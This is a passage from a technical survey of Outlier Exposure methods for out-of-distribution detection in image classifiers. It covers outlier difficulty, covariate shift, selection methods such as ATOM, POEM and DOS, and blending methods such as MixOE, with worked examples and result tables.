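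Wu and colleagues name three causes of the conflict. First, the outlier loss raises some logits while lowering others. If the classifier of cats, dogs and horses mistakes a fox for a dog, OE lowers the dog logit but also raises the cat and horse logits, although the fox is neither. Second, a logit measures distance from a flat boundary, not from the centre of a class, so an outlier can have a higher logit than a typical member of the class. Third, OE moves outliers' features into the space between the classes, where they can mix with the features of ID examples.

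The effect of closeness on this conflict is easy to calculate for the network's last layer, where each logit is a weighted sum of the features $\phi(x)$. Take an ID example $x$ of class $y$ and a surrogate outlier $x'$. Write $e_y$ for the correct label, with a 1 for class $y$ and 0 elsewhere, and $u$ for the uniform label. The inner product of the two gradients for the last layer's weights is

$$\big[(f(x)-e_y)\cdot(f(x')-u)\big]\;\big[\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')\big]$$

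Suppose the network gives a real dog probabilities of 0.8 for dog and 0.1 for each of the other classes, and the fox 0.98 for dog and 0.01 for each of the others. The first bracket is about −0.19, so the two losses pull the weights in opposite directions whenever the second bracket is positive. The second bracket is large if the fox activates the same features as the dog and zero if they share none. In this layer, outliers therefore conflict more with the training data when the network gives them similar features, even if they look different to a person.

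Wu and colleagues couldn't test this prediction, because all their surrogate outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Their argument about mixed features also applies to outliers that start far away and pass through the ID data on their way to the middle. Their results show that much of the conflict comes from the loss. ICE gives each class a centre, draws ID examples towards their class's centre and pushes outliers away from the nearest one, much as the hypersphere classifier does with its single centre. When both methods were trained from scratch with the same source of outliers, ICE was 1.5 points more accurate than OE on CIFAR-10. It was also more accurate on CIFAR-100, but its average FPR95 was slightly worse (35.0% compared with 31.8%).

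*AOE* has more direct evidence about difficulty, because it compares OE with DOE and DAL, two methods by Wang and colleagues that alter surrogate outliers to make them harder. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.6% with OE, 94.3% with DOE and 93.0% with DAL. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 76.8%, 75.7% and 75.6%, and on ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, they were 85.8%, 79.9% and 86.2%. Accuracy was lower with harder outliers in five of the six comparisons, although DOE and DAL also change how the network trains. The drop can be small, as the artificial near outliers described earlier lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by less than a point.

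### Familiar classes in an unfamiliar style

Surrogate outliers near the training data could also do harm that ordinary test accuracy may not show. A blurred photograph of a truck still shows a truck, but it lies some distance from the sharp trucks in the training data, and surrogate outliers may lie in the same area. Training the classifier to be unsure about everything in that area could make it worse at recognising blurred trucks.

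*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested OE under covariate shift of this kind. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, with and without surrogate outliers from TIN-597, a set of small ImageNet pictures that shares no categories with CIFAR-10. They tested it on nine CIFAR-10 classes from STL-10, another photo collection; on CINIC-10, a larger set with the same ten classes; and on CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of damage, including blur, fog and compression. Across these sets, OE caused the accuracy loss of over 10% mentioned earlier.

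The paper attributes the lower accuracy to explicitly training the classifier to be highly uncertain on a large and diverse set of inputs. It argues more broadly that OE leaves the classifier with only the known classes to choose from, so it still estimates which class an input belongs to, not whether the input comes from another distribution. The researchers want developers to decide whether they need detection or generalisation. A hospital, for instance, may prefer a classifier that can classify images from another hospital's machine to one that flags them all.

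A defender of OE could reply that the experiment used one surrogate set, one network and one value of $\lambda$, so it can't show that the losses are inherent in the method. The surrogate set, TIN-597, also comes from ImageNet, as do STL-10 and part of CINIC-10, so the classifier may have learned to associate the look of ImageNet pictures with outliers. Closeness would then have caused the harm, but a developer could avoid it by taking outliers from another source. The shared source doesn't readily explain the losses on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, though.

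The critique also found a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but other researchers have not reproduced this loss. In *AOE*, a ResNet-18 trained with the same surrogate set and very similar settings scored 94.6% with OE and 95.1% without it. *AOE* doesn't test accuracy under covariate shift, so its results don't address the critique's main objection.

A defender might add that rejecting a badly damaged picture is better than guessing. Supporting that reply would require measuring accuracy on only the shifted inputs that the detector accepts, which could remain high even if accuracy on all shifted inputs fell. The same paper reports that OE failed to improve detection of MNIST, but this is a weaker objection to near outliers in particular, because it concerns the gap between photographs and handwritten digits.

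### Hard outliers and easy ones

Concentrating on near outliers can also leave too little training on easy ones. Hendrycks and colleagues saw this in 2018 when they used online hard example mining, which gives more weight to the outliers with the highest loss. The classifier became slightly worse at detecting noise and other images without realistic local patterns. They concluded that hard or close outliers aren't necessarily enough to train a good detector.

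A network may need to train on some implausible textures to reject noise and smooth blobs reliably, even though these look nothing like any class.

The CIFAR-100 results in *AOE* show a similar imbalance. With TIN-597 as the surrogate set, ordinary OE cut the share of near test outliers accepted as ID from 54.8% to 30.7%, but the share of far ones only from 58.7% to 54.8%. The near test outliers were CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Part of the difference probably comes from the surrogate–test gap, since TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet both come from ImageNet. The imbalance doesn't always occur, since OE with the same surrogate set greatly improved detection of both groups for CIFAR-10.

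Hard example mining is also risky when the outlier set contains ID images. If 1% of the surrogate outliers are ID images, and the classifier's confidence puts all of them among the hardest tenth, training on only that tenth would raise the share of ID images to 10%. Taylor OE instead reduces the effect of the outliers on which the classifier is most confident. A developer therefore needs to know why an outlier is hard before deciding how much weight to give it.

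### Softer labels for outliers that resemble a class

*AOE* (2026) proposes keeping the difficult outliers and changing the prediction that OE trains the classifier to make for them. It gives the example of a school bus shown to a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks. A uniform label treats the bus as equally close to all three classes, though it looks more like a truck. The paper calls this loss of information over-softening.

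Its label, as mentioned earlier, is the network's own prediction flattened by a temperature $T$ above 1. For an outlier with logits $z$, this is

$$q_T=\text{softmax}(z/T)$$

If the logits are 4 for truck, 1 for dog and 0 for cat, the network's prediction is 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. With $T=2$, the label is 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. If the label stays fixed during the step, the derivative for the truck logit is 0.20, compared with 0.60 for a uniform label. Training also adjusts $T$. One term in the loss moves the label towards uniform, and another moves the prediction towards the label. *AOE* either updates $T$ and the network in turn or trains them jointly. In joint training, both terms also act on the network.

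However, the label changes with the prediction. A prediction can match its own flattened copy only if all the logits are equal, so the outlier loss is still lowest at a uniform prediction. *AOE* therefore only weakens the pull towards uniform. The classification loss, which pulls the other way on real trucks, can then preserve more of the resemblance between a bus and a truck.

The paper's theoretical case for softer labels is weaker. It defines the separation $\Delta$ as the average top probability on ID data minus the average on outliers, and derives the upper limit

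$$\Delta\le\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_i}}-g(\mu_o)-\tfrac12\,g'(\mu_o)\,v_o^2+R,\qquad g(\mu)=\frac{1}{1+(k-1)e^{-\mu}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\mu_o$ are the average gaps between the two largest logits on ID data and on outliers, $v_o^2$ is the variance of the gap on outliers, and $R$ collects smaller terms. The proof assumes that $\mu_o$ is at most $\ln(k-1)$, and in that range both $g$ and its derivative $g'$ fall as $\mu_o$ falls. If the variance and $R$ stay the same, the limit is therefore highest when $\mu_o$ is zero, as it is for uniform predictions. The paper, however, concludes that shrinking the outliers' gap too far reduces the separation. The conflict over features that buses and trucks share is a better argument for softer labels.

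The experimental results are more encouraging. The table shows the percentage of test outliers that a ResNet-18 accepted as ID when using the jointly trained version of *AOE*. For ImageNet-200, the surrogate outliers came from the other 800 ImageNet classes.

| ID data | Test outliers | No outliers | OE | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.2 | 19.8 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.7 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
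| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.8 | 30.7 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.7 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 54.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.4 | 35.2 | 33.1 |

AOE beat OE in every row and had slightly higher ordinary accuracy on all three datasets. The largest gain was on far test outliers for CIFAR-100, but it depended heavily on the network. A Wide ResNet improved only from 36.3% to 35.0% on the same test.

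*AOE* also tests random soft labels, which contain no information about resemblance. On far outliers for CIFAR-100, these lowered the share accepted from 54.8% to 50.2%, about half of AOE's improvement. On CIFAR-10, random labels did not help with far outliers, so resemblance may well matter there. According to *AOE*, the method's advantage shrinks when the surrogate outliers are far from every known class, because its labels then become nearly uniform.

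### Measuring the right difficulty

A developer can define "the right difficulty" precisely by measuring how the classifier responds to the outliers. Outliers are too easy to add much if the classifier's predictions on them are nearly uniform before OE training. They are probably useful if its predictions are confident at first and become uniform during training, as long as it still performs well on other data. Outliers on which it stays confident need inspection, because they may be ID examples or may differ from a known class in ways the classifier can't detect.

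A person can estimate contamination by checking a random sample of the outliers by hand. If none of 300 belongs to a known class, the contamination rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence.

The developer can measure the other harms on data kept out of training, using ordinary ID images to check for lost accuracy and false alarms, and ID images with changes such as blur or a different camera to check for lost tolerance of covariate shift. Validation outliers should range from near classes to noise, so that progress on hard cases doesn't hide a decline on easy ones. The developer can then choose the surrogate set that helps the detector catch the most validation outliers while keeping accuracy on both kinds of ID data within a preset limit.

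Whether surrogate outliers are too close to the training data depends on the classifier and the loss. A fox is a much harder outlier for a classifier trained to recognize dogs than for one trained on house numbers. A set of outliers that lowers accuracy with OE may raise it with ICE.

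## How can useful outliers be picked from a large pool?

A classifier's response to an outlier shows how difficult that outlier is, so a developer can use these responses to choose useful pictures from a pool of millions. A choice made before training would soon be out of date, because outliers become easier as the network learns. Selection methods therefore repeat a short loop throughout training:

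1. Draw a random set of candidates from the pool.
2. Score every candidate with the current network.
3. Keep some of the candidates.
4. Train on the ID data and the kept outliers, usually for one epoch.
5. Return to the first step with the updated network.

Plain OE keeps candidates at random, while ATOM, POEM and DOS score them and differ mainly in which ones they keep. In their CIFAR experiments, FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted as ID, averaged over six test sets of house numbers, textures and scenes.

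### ATOM: hard candidates, but not always the hardest

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) found in *ATOM* that most random outliers soon become too easy to be useful. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with an extra class for outliers and regularly scored 400,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. The network soon gave most of them an outlier probability near 1. A picture with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01 to the loss, so it hardly changes the network.

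ATOM draws $N$ candidates and ranks them by outlier probability, from lowest to highest, so the hardest come first. It skips the first $qN$ and keeps the next $n$. For the CIFAR datasets, $N$ is 400,000 and $n$ is 100,000. With $q=0.125$, ATOM skips the 50,000 hardest candidates and trains on those ranked 50,001 to 150,000. It also trains adversarially, slightly altering half of the outliers to make them look more like ID data.

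Skipping some candidates guards against contamination, since an unnoticed picture of a cat would rank among the hardest for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The table shows FPR95 on unaltered test images for several values of $q$.

| $q$ | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 2.24 | 44.38 |
| 0.125 | 1.30 | 1.69 | 26.91 |
| 0.25 | 1.36 | 2.34 | 32.43 |
| 0.5 | 2.11 | 4.03 | 32.30 |
| 0.75 | 2.91 | 5.35 | 38.56 |

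Keeping the hardest candidates worked best for house numbers, which are unlike the pictures in the pool, but skipping some of them helped for the CIFAR datasets, whose classes also appear in the pool. When Chen and colleagues replaced the pool with ImageNet-RC, random 32 × 32 crops from a shrunken ImageNet, skipping none ($q=0$) was best for all three datasets. They attribute this to ImageNet-RC having far fewer near-duplicates of the ID images.

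A developer therefore has to tune $q$ for each combination of classifier and pool. Chen and colleagues tuned it on separate images from 80 Million Tiny Images, averaging results over unaltered, corrupted and attacked versions. On this basis they chose $q = 0.5$ for CIFAR-100, although 0.125 later did better on unaltered test images.

The fairest test of the selection rule compares ATOM with the same adversarial training on random outliers. Selection lowered FPR95 from 2.7% to 1.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.5% to 32.3% on CIFAR-100. When an attacker altered the test outliers, selection lowered FPR95 from 44.3% to 20.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.3% to 38.7% on CIFAR-100. ATOM trains on as many outliers per epoch as the OE baseline, so a larger training set doesn't explain its advantage over OE. However, ATOM must score four candidates for each one it keeps. Each figure comes from a single training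 run.

### Why mining might help in theory

Chen and colleagues support the method with a simple model. The ID data form a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, and the detector accepts every input inside a ball. A small share $\nu$ of the pool lies just outside the cloud, an equal share is ID examples, and the rest are outliers far from the cloud.

Suppose one detector's ball is centred on the cloud of ID data and another's is slightly off centre. Both reject the obvious outliers, so those examples are no help in telling which detector is better. Training treats the ID examples in the pool as outliers, so it penalises the better detector more, because the well-centred ball accepts more of them. Only the outliers near the edge are useful for comparing the two. The proposed remedy is to estimate the centre from the labelled ID data and keep only the pool examples whose distance from it lies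 in a chosen interval $[a,b]$. The lower limit removes ID examples and the upper limit removes the obvious outliers.

The paper proves that this can reduce the number of ID examples needed from about $d/\gamma^2$ to about $d/\gamma^4$, where $\gamma$ measures the margin between ID data and test outliers. With 10,000 dimensions and $\gamma=d^{1/8}\approx3.2$, the number falls from 1,000 to 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

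However, the theorem also requires a pool whose size grows with $e^{C\gamma^4}/\nu^2$, where $C$ is a constant. In the same example $\gamma^4$ is 100, so even with $C=1$ the pool would need more than $10^{43}$ examples. A second theorem requires roughly $d/(\nu^2\gamma^2)$ examples, or about ten million with $\nu=1\%$, but it assumes that the edge outliers cover every direction evenly. The model gives a good reason to discard obvious outliers, but it doesn't predict how much a real network will gain.

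### POEM: candidates near an uncertain boundary

ATOM relies on the network's current scores, which may be wrong for kinds of outlier that it has rarely seen. Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, call this greedy selection and propose taking the uncertainty of the scores into account. They define a boundary score

$$G(x)=-|f(x)|,\qquad f(x)=\ln\frac{p(\text{outlier}\mid x)}{p(\text{ID}\mid x)}$$

The score is highest, at zero, for a candidate that is equally likely to be an outlier or an ID example. It falls to about −2.9 when the outlier probability is either 5% or 95%. A picture of a known class therefore gets a low score if its outlier probability is estimated accurately, so POEM doesn't need a setting like $q$.

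The true value of $f$ is unknown, so POEM estimates it as $w^\top\phi(x)$, a weighted sum of the features in the network's last hidden layer. It finds the weights by Bayesian linear regression, which produces a probability distribution over possible weights instead of one best set. The regression uses a target of 3 for outliers and −3 for ID examples, corresponding to outlier probabilities of about 95% and 5%. Before any data, the weights have a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance $\Sigma$. Afterwards they follow

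$$w\sim\mathcal N\big(\sigma^{-2}A^{-1}\Phi y,\;A^{-1}\big),\qquad A=\sigma^{-2}\Phi\Phi^\top+\Sigma^{-1}$$

where the columns of $\Phi$ are recent feature vectors, $y$ lists their targets and $\sigma^2$ is the assumed variance of the noise in the targets. The more often a feature has appeared, the larger $A$ becomes in its direction, and the more certain its weight.

At the start of each epoch, POEM draws one set of weights from this distribution and ranks the candidates as if those weights were correct. This is Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance exploitation (using the best current estimate) with exploration (trying options whose value is uncertain).

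Suppose candidate A has a known $f$ of 1.5, while the estimate for candidate B has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. Greedy selection by the mean always picks A, because 1.5 is closer to zero. Thompson sampling ranks B first about 21% of the time, when the value drawn for B lies between −1.5 and 1.5. If POEM trains on B with a target of 3 and a noise variance of 1, B's standard deviation falls to 0.89 and its chance of ranking first falls to about 5%. POEM therefore selects some uncertain candidates and gradually stops selecting them if they turn out to be easy.

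One weakness of the method is that it gives every outlier the same target of 3, however close the outlier is to the boundary, because the true probabilities are unknown. Ming and colleagues argue that the method can still find new outliers nearer to the estimated boundary.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they drew 400,000 candidates from ImageNet-RC and trained on 50,000 of them. They used the same numbers for every method trained with outliers. The table gives FPR95, and "Greedy" is the version of ATOM without adversarial training.

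| Selection | Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Energy | 4.62 | 19.25 |
| Greedy | Extra class | 4.38 | 19.96 |
| POEM | Extra class | 2.81 | 17.11 |
| POEM | Energy | 2.54 | 15.14 |

With the energy loss, POEM's selection lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 by 4.1 points compared with random selection. POEM beat greedy selection by 4.8 points, of which about 2.9 came from the selection rule and 2.0 from the loss. Tripling the number of random outliers lowered FPR95 only from 19.25% to 19.19%. POEM's selection roughly doubled the training time, from 5.0 hours to 10.3.

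POEM seems to need a large pool. Halving the pool for CIFAR-10 raised FPR95 from 2.54% to 4.23%, which removed most of POEM's advantage over random selection. Ming and colleagues describe POEM as insensitive to pool size because AUROC fell only from 99.40% to 99.29%.

### DOS: one hard outlier from each cluster

ATOM and POEM score candidates individually, so they can fill the training set with near-copies of the same useful outlier. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *DOS*, looked for this problem in 300,000 still-available pictures from the withdrawn Tiny Images collection. They grouped similar pictures into six clusters and found that greedy selection took nearly twice as many from one cluster as from another. Training on outliers spread over all six clusters also led to a much lower FPR95 than training on the same number from a single cluster, which is consistent with the earlier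 evidence that more classes of outlier improve detection.

DOS therefore works on a small group of candidates at each training step. It uses K-means to divide them into as many clusters as there are ID images in the training batch (64 in the experiments), then keeps the candidate with the lowest outlier probability from each cluster. K-means chooses clusters that minimise the squared distances between feature vectors and the centre of their cluster.

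Before clustering, DOS divides each feature vector by its length, keeping only its direction. Without this step, K-means may group pictures by how strongly the network responds to them instead of by what they show.

For example, the classifier of cats, dogs and horses now has an extra outlier class, and the pool holds three animals and three vehicles. Training can use any two of the six.

| Candidate | Features | Direction after normalisation | Outlier probability |
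|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | (8, 1) | (0.99, 0.12) | 0.20 |
| Coyote | (7, 1) | (0.99, 0.14) | 0.25 |
| Fox | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.40 |
| Bus | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| Bicycle | (1, 2) | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.70 |
| Tram | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.80 |

Greedy selection picks the wolf and the coyote because they have the lowest outlier probabilities, so the network learns a lot about wild dogs but nothing new about vehicles.

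Running k-means with two clusters on the raw features doesn't solve this. It puts the wolf and coyote in one cluster, because their vectors are long, and the other four candidates in the second. The total squared distance to the cluster centers is 6.0, compared with 22.7 for a division into animals and vehicles. Taking the hardest candidate from each cluster gives the wolf and the fox, which are both animals.

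After normalisation, the feature vectors of the three animals point in almost the same direction and form one cluster, while those of the vehicles form the other. DOS then picks the wolf and the bus. The bus is an easier outlier than the coyote, so the selection is more varied but less difficult. Picking one picture per cluster also limits the damage from overlooked dog pictures, which could take at most one place per cluster, but unlike ATOM, DOS has no step for skipping them.

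Jiang and colleagues compared random, greedy and clustered selection with the same extra-class loss. By default they selected as many outliers as there were ID training examples, and they used the same training settings for all methods, so these comparisons also use equal numbers of outliers. The table gives FPR95. In its last row, the ID data came from ten ImageNet classes and the pool from the other 990, and the test outliers were plants, scenes and textures.

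| ID data | Pool | Random | Greedy | DOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 300,000 Tiny Images | 39.9 | 50.2 | 24.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 7.6 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet-10 | 990 ImageNet classes | 28.5 | 52.6 | 20.7 |

DOS did best in every row, and greedy selection did worse than random selection. Contamination with known classes could explain part of greedy selection's failure with the Tiny Images pool. A lack of variety is a better explanation for its failure with the ImageNet pool, because the 990 classes in that pool exclude the ten known ones.

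POEM's advantage also disappeared with the smaller Tiny Images pool. Jiang and colleagues used the energy loss for all methods and measured an FPR95 of 55.7% for POEM, 37.7% for random selection and 29.4% for DOS. Both research groups were testing their own method, so it isn't surprising that each came out ahead. Still, the reversal shows that a selection rule that improves detection with one pool may worsen it with another.

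DOS is sensitive to the clustering algorithm. On ImageNet-10, replacing K-means with agglomerative clustering, which builds groups by repeatedly merging similar ones, raised FPR95 from 20.7% to 38.4%, ten points worse than random selection. The size of the pool mattered less, and DOS still reached 22.0% with a quarter of the pictures. Clustering took 12% of the training time in the experiment with Tiny Images.

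### Pools that mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The inputs a deployed classifier receives form a pool that takes no extra effort to collect. They come from the setting in which the detector will be used, so the outliers among them may resemble future outliers more than web pictures do. But the pool also contains many ordinary ID inputs, and nothing in it is labeled as ID or outlier. Skipping a fixed share of hard candidates is a crude solution, because the developer may not know how much of the pool is ID.

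Semantically coherent OOD detection (SCOOD) is a benchmark setting for this problem. The developer has labelled ID images and an unlabelled pool that contains both known and unknown classes. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for the labelled images and Tiny ImageNet for the pool. The test sets are divided by what the pictures show, not by which dataset they come from, so a truck from Tiny ImageNet counts as ID for a CIFAR-10 classifier even though its style is different. A detector therefore can't score well merely by recognising the look of CIFAR pictures.

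Earlier SCOOD methods cluster the labelled and unlabelled images together. If one known class makes up more than a set share of a cluster, they give every unlabelled image in it that class's label. With a threshold of 80%, a cluster of 85 labelled trucks and 15 unlabelled images would add 15 images labelled as trucks to the training data. The methods treat all other unlabelled images as outliers. Peng and colleagues object that clusters are unreliable early in training, and that training on the resulting errors makes later clusters worse.

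Their alternative, Predictive Sample Assignment, lets the method leave a picture out. It scores each picture with the negative of the energy score used in energy fine-tuning, so a high score means that the picture looks familiar. After 30 epochs of training on labelled data alone, the method takes two thresholds from the scores of the labelled images. For CIFAR-10, these are the 90th and 30th percentiles:

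- If a picture scores above the 90th percentile, the method adds it to the ID data with the class that the network predicts.
- If it scores below the 30th percentile, the method uses it as a surrogate outlier.
- If it scores in between, the method discards it for that epoch.

The network trains on the selected pictures with the OE loss for the outliers. A contrastive loss also pulls pictures of the same class together and pushes them away from other classes, treating all the outliers as one class. After 200 epochs, the method trains on the final selection for another 200.

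The thresholds don't keep all ID pictures out of the outliers. If the unlabelled ID pictures had the same distribution of scores as the labelled ones, the first selection would add 10% of them to the ID data and discard 60%, but it would still use 30% as outliers. Lowering the second threshold would reduce this error but discard more real outliers. Moving it to the first percentile, with the upper threshold fixed, raised FPR95 from 13.1% to 34.9%.

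The table gives FPR95 with the maximum softmax probability as the detection score. UDG and ET-OOD are the earlier methods based on clustering.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| OE on the unfiltered pool | 50.5 | 80.1 |
| UDG | 36.2 | 75.5 |
| ET-OOD | 22.8 | 76.9 |
| Predictive Sample Assignment without retraining | 19.0 | 67.6 |
| Predictive Sample Assignment | 13.1 | 60.4 |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier trained without the pool had an FPR95 of 46.0%, so using the pool unfiltered was worse than not using it. Predictive Sample Assignment had an FPR95 of 20.5% when it couldn't discard pictures, which suggests that leaving out doubtful cases explains much of its success. The number of outliers varies across these comparisons because each method decides how many pictures to use. The full version of Predictive Sample Assignment also trains for twice as long, but the method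 beat ET-OOD even without the second round of training, and retraining ET-OOD made it slightly worse on both datasets.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2022) studied a similar setting with unlabelled data from deployment, and treated it as a constrained optimisation problem. In principle, this approach can train a detector without deciding which individual pictures are outliers. Let $\pi$ be the share of OOD inputs in the pool, $a$ the false alarm rate on ID inputs and $m$ the share of outliers that the detector misses. It accepts a share

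$$(1-\pi)(1-a)+\pi m$$

of the pool. The labelled ID data let the developer hold $a$ at, say, 5%. The first term is then fixed, so the detector that accepts the smallest share of the pool also misses the fewest outliers.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 inputs are OOD. At a 5% false alarm rate, every detector accepts 760 of the 800 ID inputs. If one detector accepts 800 inputs in total and another accepts 780, the first has missed 40 outliers and the second 20. The developer can tell that the second is better without knowing which inputs were outliers or how many there were.

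This reasoning guarantees the right ranking only if the ID inputs in the pool come from the same distribution as the labelled ones and the pool is large enough for reliable estimates. If a hospital installs a new camera, the false alarm rate measured on the old labelled pictures no longer applies to the new ones. A detector could then have a lower acceptance rate because it rejects familiar conditions photographed with the new camera. The SCOOD benchmarks contain a similar shift, because the unlabelled trucks from Tiny ImageNet differ in style from those in CIFAR-10.

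### What selection can't supply

A selection rule can change how often each kind of outlier appears in training, but it can't add a kind that the pool lacks. If the six-picture pool contained only animals, DOS could spread its choices over wolves and foxes but couldn't choose a bus. The theorem in *ATOM* has the same limitation, since it assumes that the pool contains outliers on every side of the ID data.

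The CIFAR-100 results of Jiang and colleagues show how much the pool can matter. Random selection from ImageNet-RC had an FPR95 of 7.6%, far better than the 24.4% for DOS with Tiny Images. On photographs of scenes, DOS accepted 59.6% of the outliers with Tiny Images, more than the 54.9% for random selection, but only 12.7% with ImageNet-RC. ImageNet-RC is also about four times as large, so its extra variety may not explain the whole improvement. Some of the test sets may also resemble ImageNet-RC more closely, which would narrow the surrogate–test gap.

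A pool gathered in deployment has the same limit, because it contains only inputs the classifier has received so far. Ming and colleagues acknowledge that Outlier Exposure may not be the best approach when the available outliers are few or very different from the ID data, and they suggest making artificial outliers instead.

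## How can collected outliers be altered to cover more unseen inputs?

A selection rule can only choose outliers already in the pool, but a developer can alter those outliers to make new ones. Some methods blend two pictures, while others change an outlier's pixels or the way the network processes it. An altered outlier must differ enough from the original to add something to training, but it must not become an ID example, or the outlier loss will do the same damage as contamination.

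### Blending outliers with ID images

In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers whose classes are very similar. They built four tests from photographs of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. They trained each classifier on 90 to 200 classes from one subject, such as species of bird, and held out another 12 to 55 classes from the same subject as near test outliers. Photographs of the other three subjects served as far outliers. With classes this narrow, a new species is clearly an outlier, whereas on CIFAR-10 it is debatable whether a classifier with a cat class should reject a leopard.

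The surrogate outliers were general web photographs, from which the researchers had removed 491,000 pictures related to the four subjects. With these, OE greatly improved detection of far outliers but slightly worsened detection of near ones. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the features that a normally trained network computes, the surrogate outliers surrounded the far test outliers. Many of the near ones lay closer to the known classes or among them, in regions the surrogate outliers didn't cover.

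Their method, MixOE, fills this region with blends. For an ID image $x_{\text{in}}$ with correct label $e_y$ and a surrogate outlier $x_{\text{out}}$, it computes

$$\tilde x = a\,x_{\text{in}}+(1-a)\,x_{\text{out}},\qquad \tilde y = a\,e_y+(1-a)\,\mathcal U$$

and trains the classifier to output $\tilde y$ for $\tilde x$, alongside the usual classification loss. The share $a$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The target confidence falls in a straight line from 1 at $a=1$ to $1/k$ at $a=0$, where the blend is just the outlier and the loss is the same as in OE.

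Suppose MixOE trains the classifier of cats, dogs and horses on a blend of a cat photograph and a bicycle photograph, with $a=0.7$. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the cat photograph and 100 in the bicycle photograph becomes 170 in the blend. The target is 0.8 for cat and 0.1 for each of the other classes. With $a=0.2$, the target is 0.47 for cat and 0.27 for each of the others.

A second version pastes a piece of one picture into the other instead of blending the pixels. Its results in the table are the percentage of outliers the detector catches while accepting 95% of ID images, averaged over three ways of choosing the held-out classes.

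| ID data | Near, no outliers | Near, OE | Near, MixOE | Far, no outliers | Far, OE | Far, MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 21.4 | 20.1 | 29.5 | 71.2 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Cars | 56.1 | 52.5 | 68.9 | 87.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Butterflies | 32.8 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 88.5 | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Birds | 22.4 | 21.4 | 26.7 | 68.7 | 98.0 | 91.9 |

MixOE improved detection of near outliers on all four subjects, using half as many surrogate outliers per training step as OE. Still, it missed nearly three quarters of the unfamiliar birds and detected fewer far outliers than OE on the bird dataset. MixOE raised ordinary accuracy by 1.1 points on average, whereas OE lowered it by 0.3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that blends that are mostly an ID image act as extra training data, which is useful when a class has only tens of photographs.

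In tests of MixOE's separate parts, blending ID images only with each other improved detection of near outliers less than the full method did and rarely helped with far ones. Combining this blending with ordinary OE, as two separate losses, lowered accuracy by up to 10%. The two losses set very different targets for inputs with similar features, which MixOE avoids by changing the target gradually.

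However, the share of the picture is only a rough measure of how much of the object remains. A patch pasted over 30% of a bird photograph may hide the bird's head or only some sky, but the target is the same in both cases.

### Blending logits instead of pixels

Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, moved the blending to the network's output. Their method computes the logits $z$ of the ID image and the outlier separately, blends them, and trains the softmax of the result to match MixOE's target $\tilde y$:

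$$\tilde z = a\,z(x_{\text{in}})+(1-a)\,z(x_{\text{out}})$$

A second loss term, $\lVert\tilde z-z(\tilde x)\rVert_2$, measures the distance between these blended logits and the logits of the blended image. It penalises abrupt changes in the network's output as one image is blended into the other.

Blending logits worked poorly without the second term. With MixOE's usual distribution of $a$, FPR95 on birds was 12.8% for blended logits and 3.5% for MixOE. MixOE also did better on aircraft and butterflies.

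A likely reason is that the target conflicts with good predictions. Suppose the cat photograph has logits of 6, 0 and 0, so the classifier is almost certain, and the bicycle has three logits of 0, the output OE trains for. An equal blend has logits of 3, 0 and 0, which give the cat class 91%. The target is only 67%, so the loss penalises the network even though its predictions for the cat and the bicycle are both right.

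Adding the second term lowered FPR95 on birds to 0.8% with blended logits and 0.4% with MixOE. It also lowered MixOE's accuracy on birds from 84.9% to 79.6%, though accuracy on aircraft rose slightly.

Shinohara and colleagues describe the same kind of held-out-class test as the original MixOE experiments, but their error rates are far lower. Bird classifiers trained with MixOE accepted 3.5% of outliers in their test, compared with about 73% of near outliers in the original. A difference this large suggests that the two tests weren't equally hard, so the new results are weak evidence about outliers very close to the known classes.

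### Blending outliers with each other

The method diverseMix, from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, leaves the ID images alone and blends pairs of surrogate outliers. It rests on the paper's upper bound for a detector's error, which, as explained earlier, more kinds of outlier can't raise. Leaving out terms for the complexity of the network and the size of the sample, the bound is

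$$\text{error}(h)\;\le\;\text{training error}+\text{reducible error}+\sup_{h'\in\mathcal H_{\text{aux}}}\epsilon(h',h^*)$$

Here $\mathcal H_{\text{aux}}$ is the set of detectors that do best on the ID data and surrogate outliers, and $h^*$ is a detector that does best on the inputs seen in deployment. The function $\epsilon$ measures how often two detectors disagree on those inputs. Good training can shrink the first two terms. The last term is the largest disagreement still possible after perfect training, and it depends on the surrogate set.

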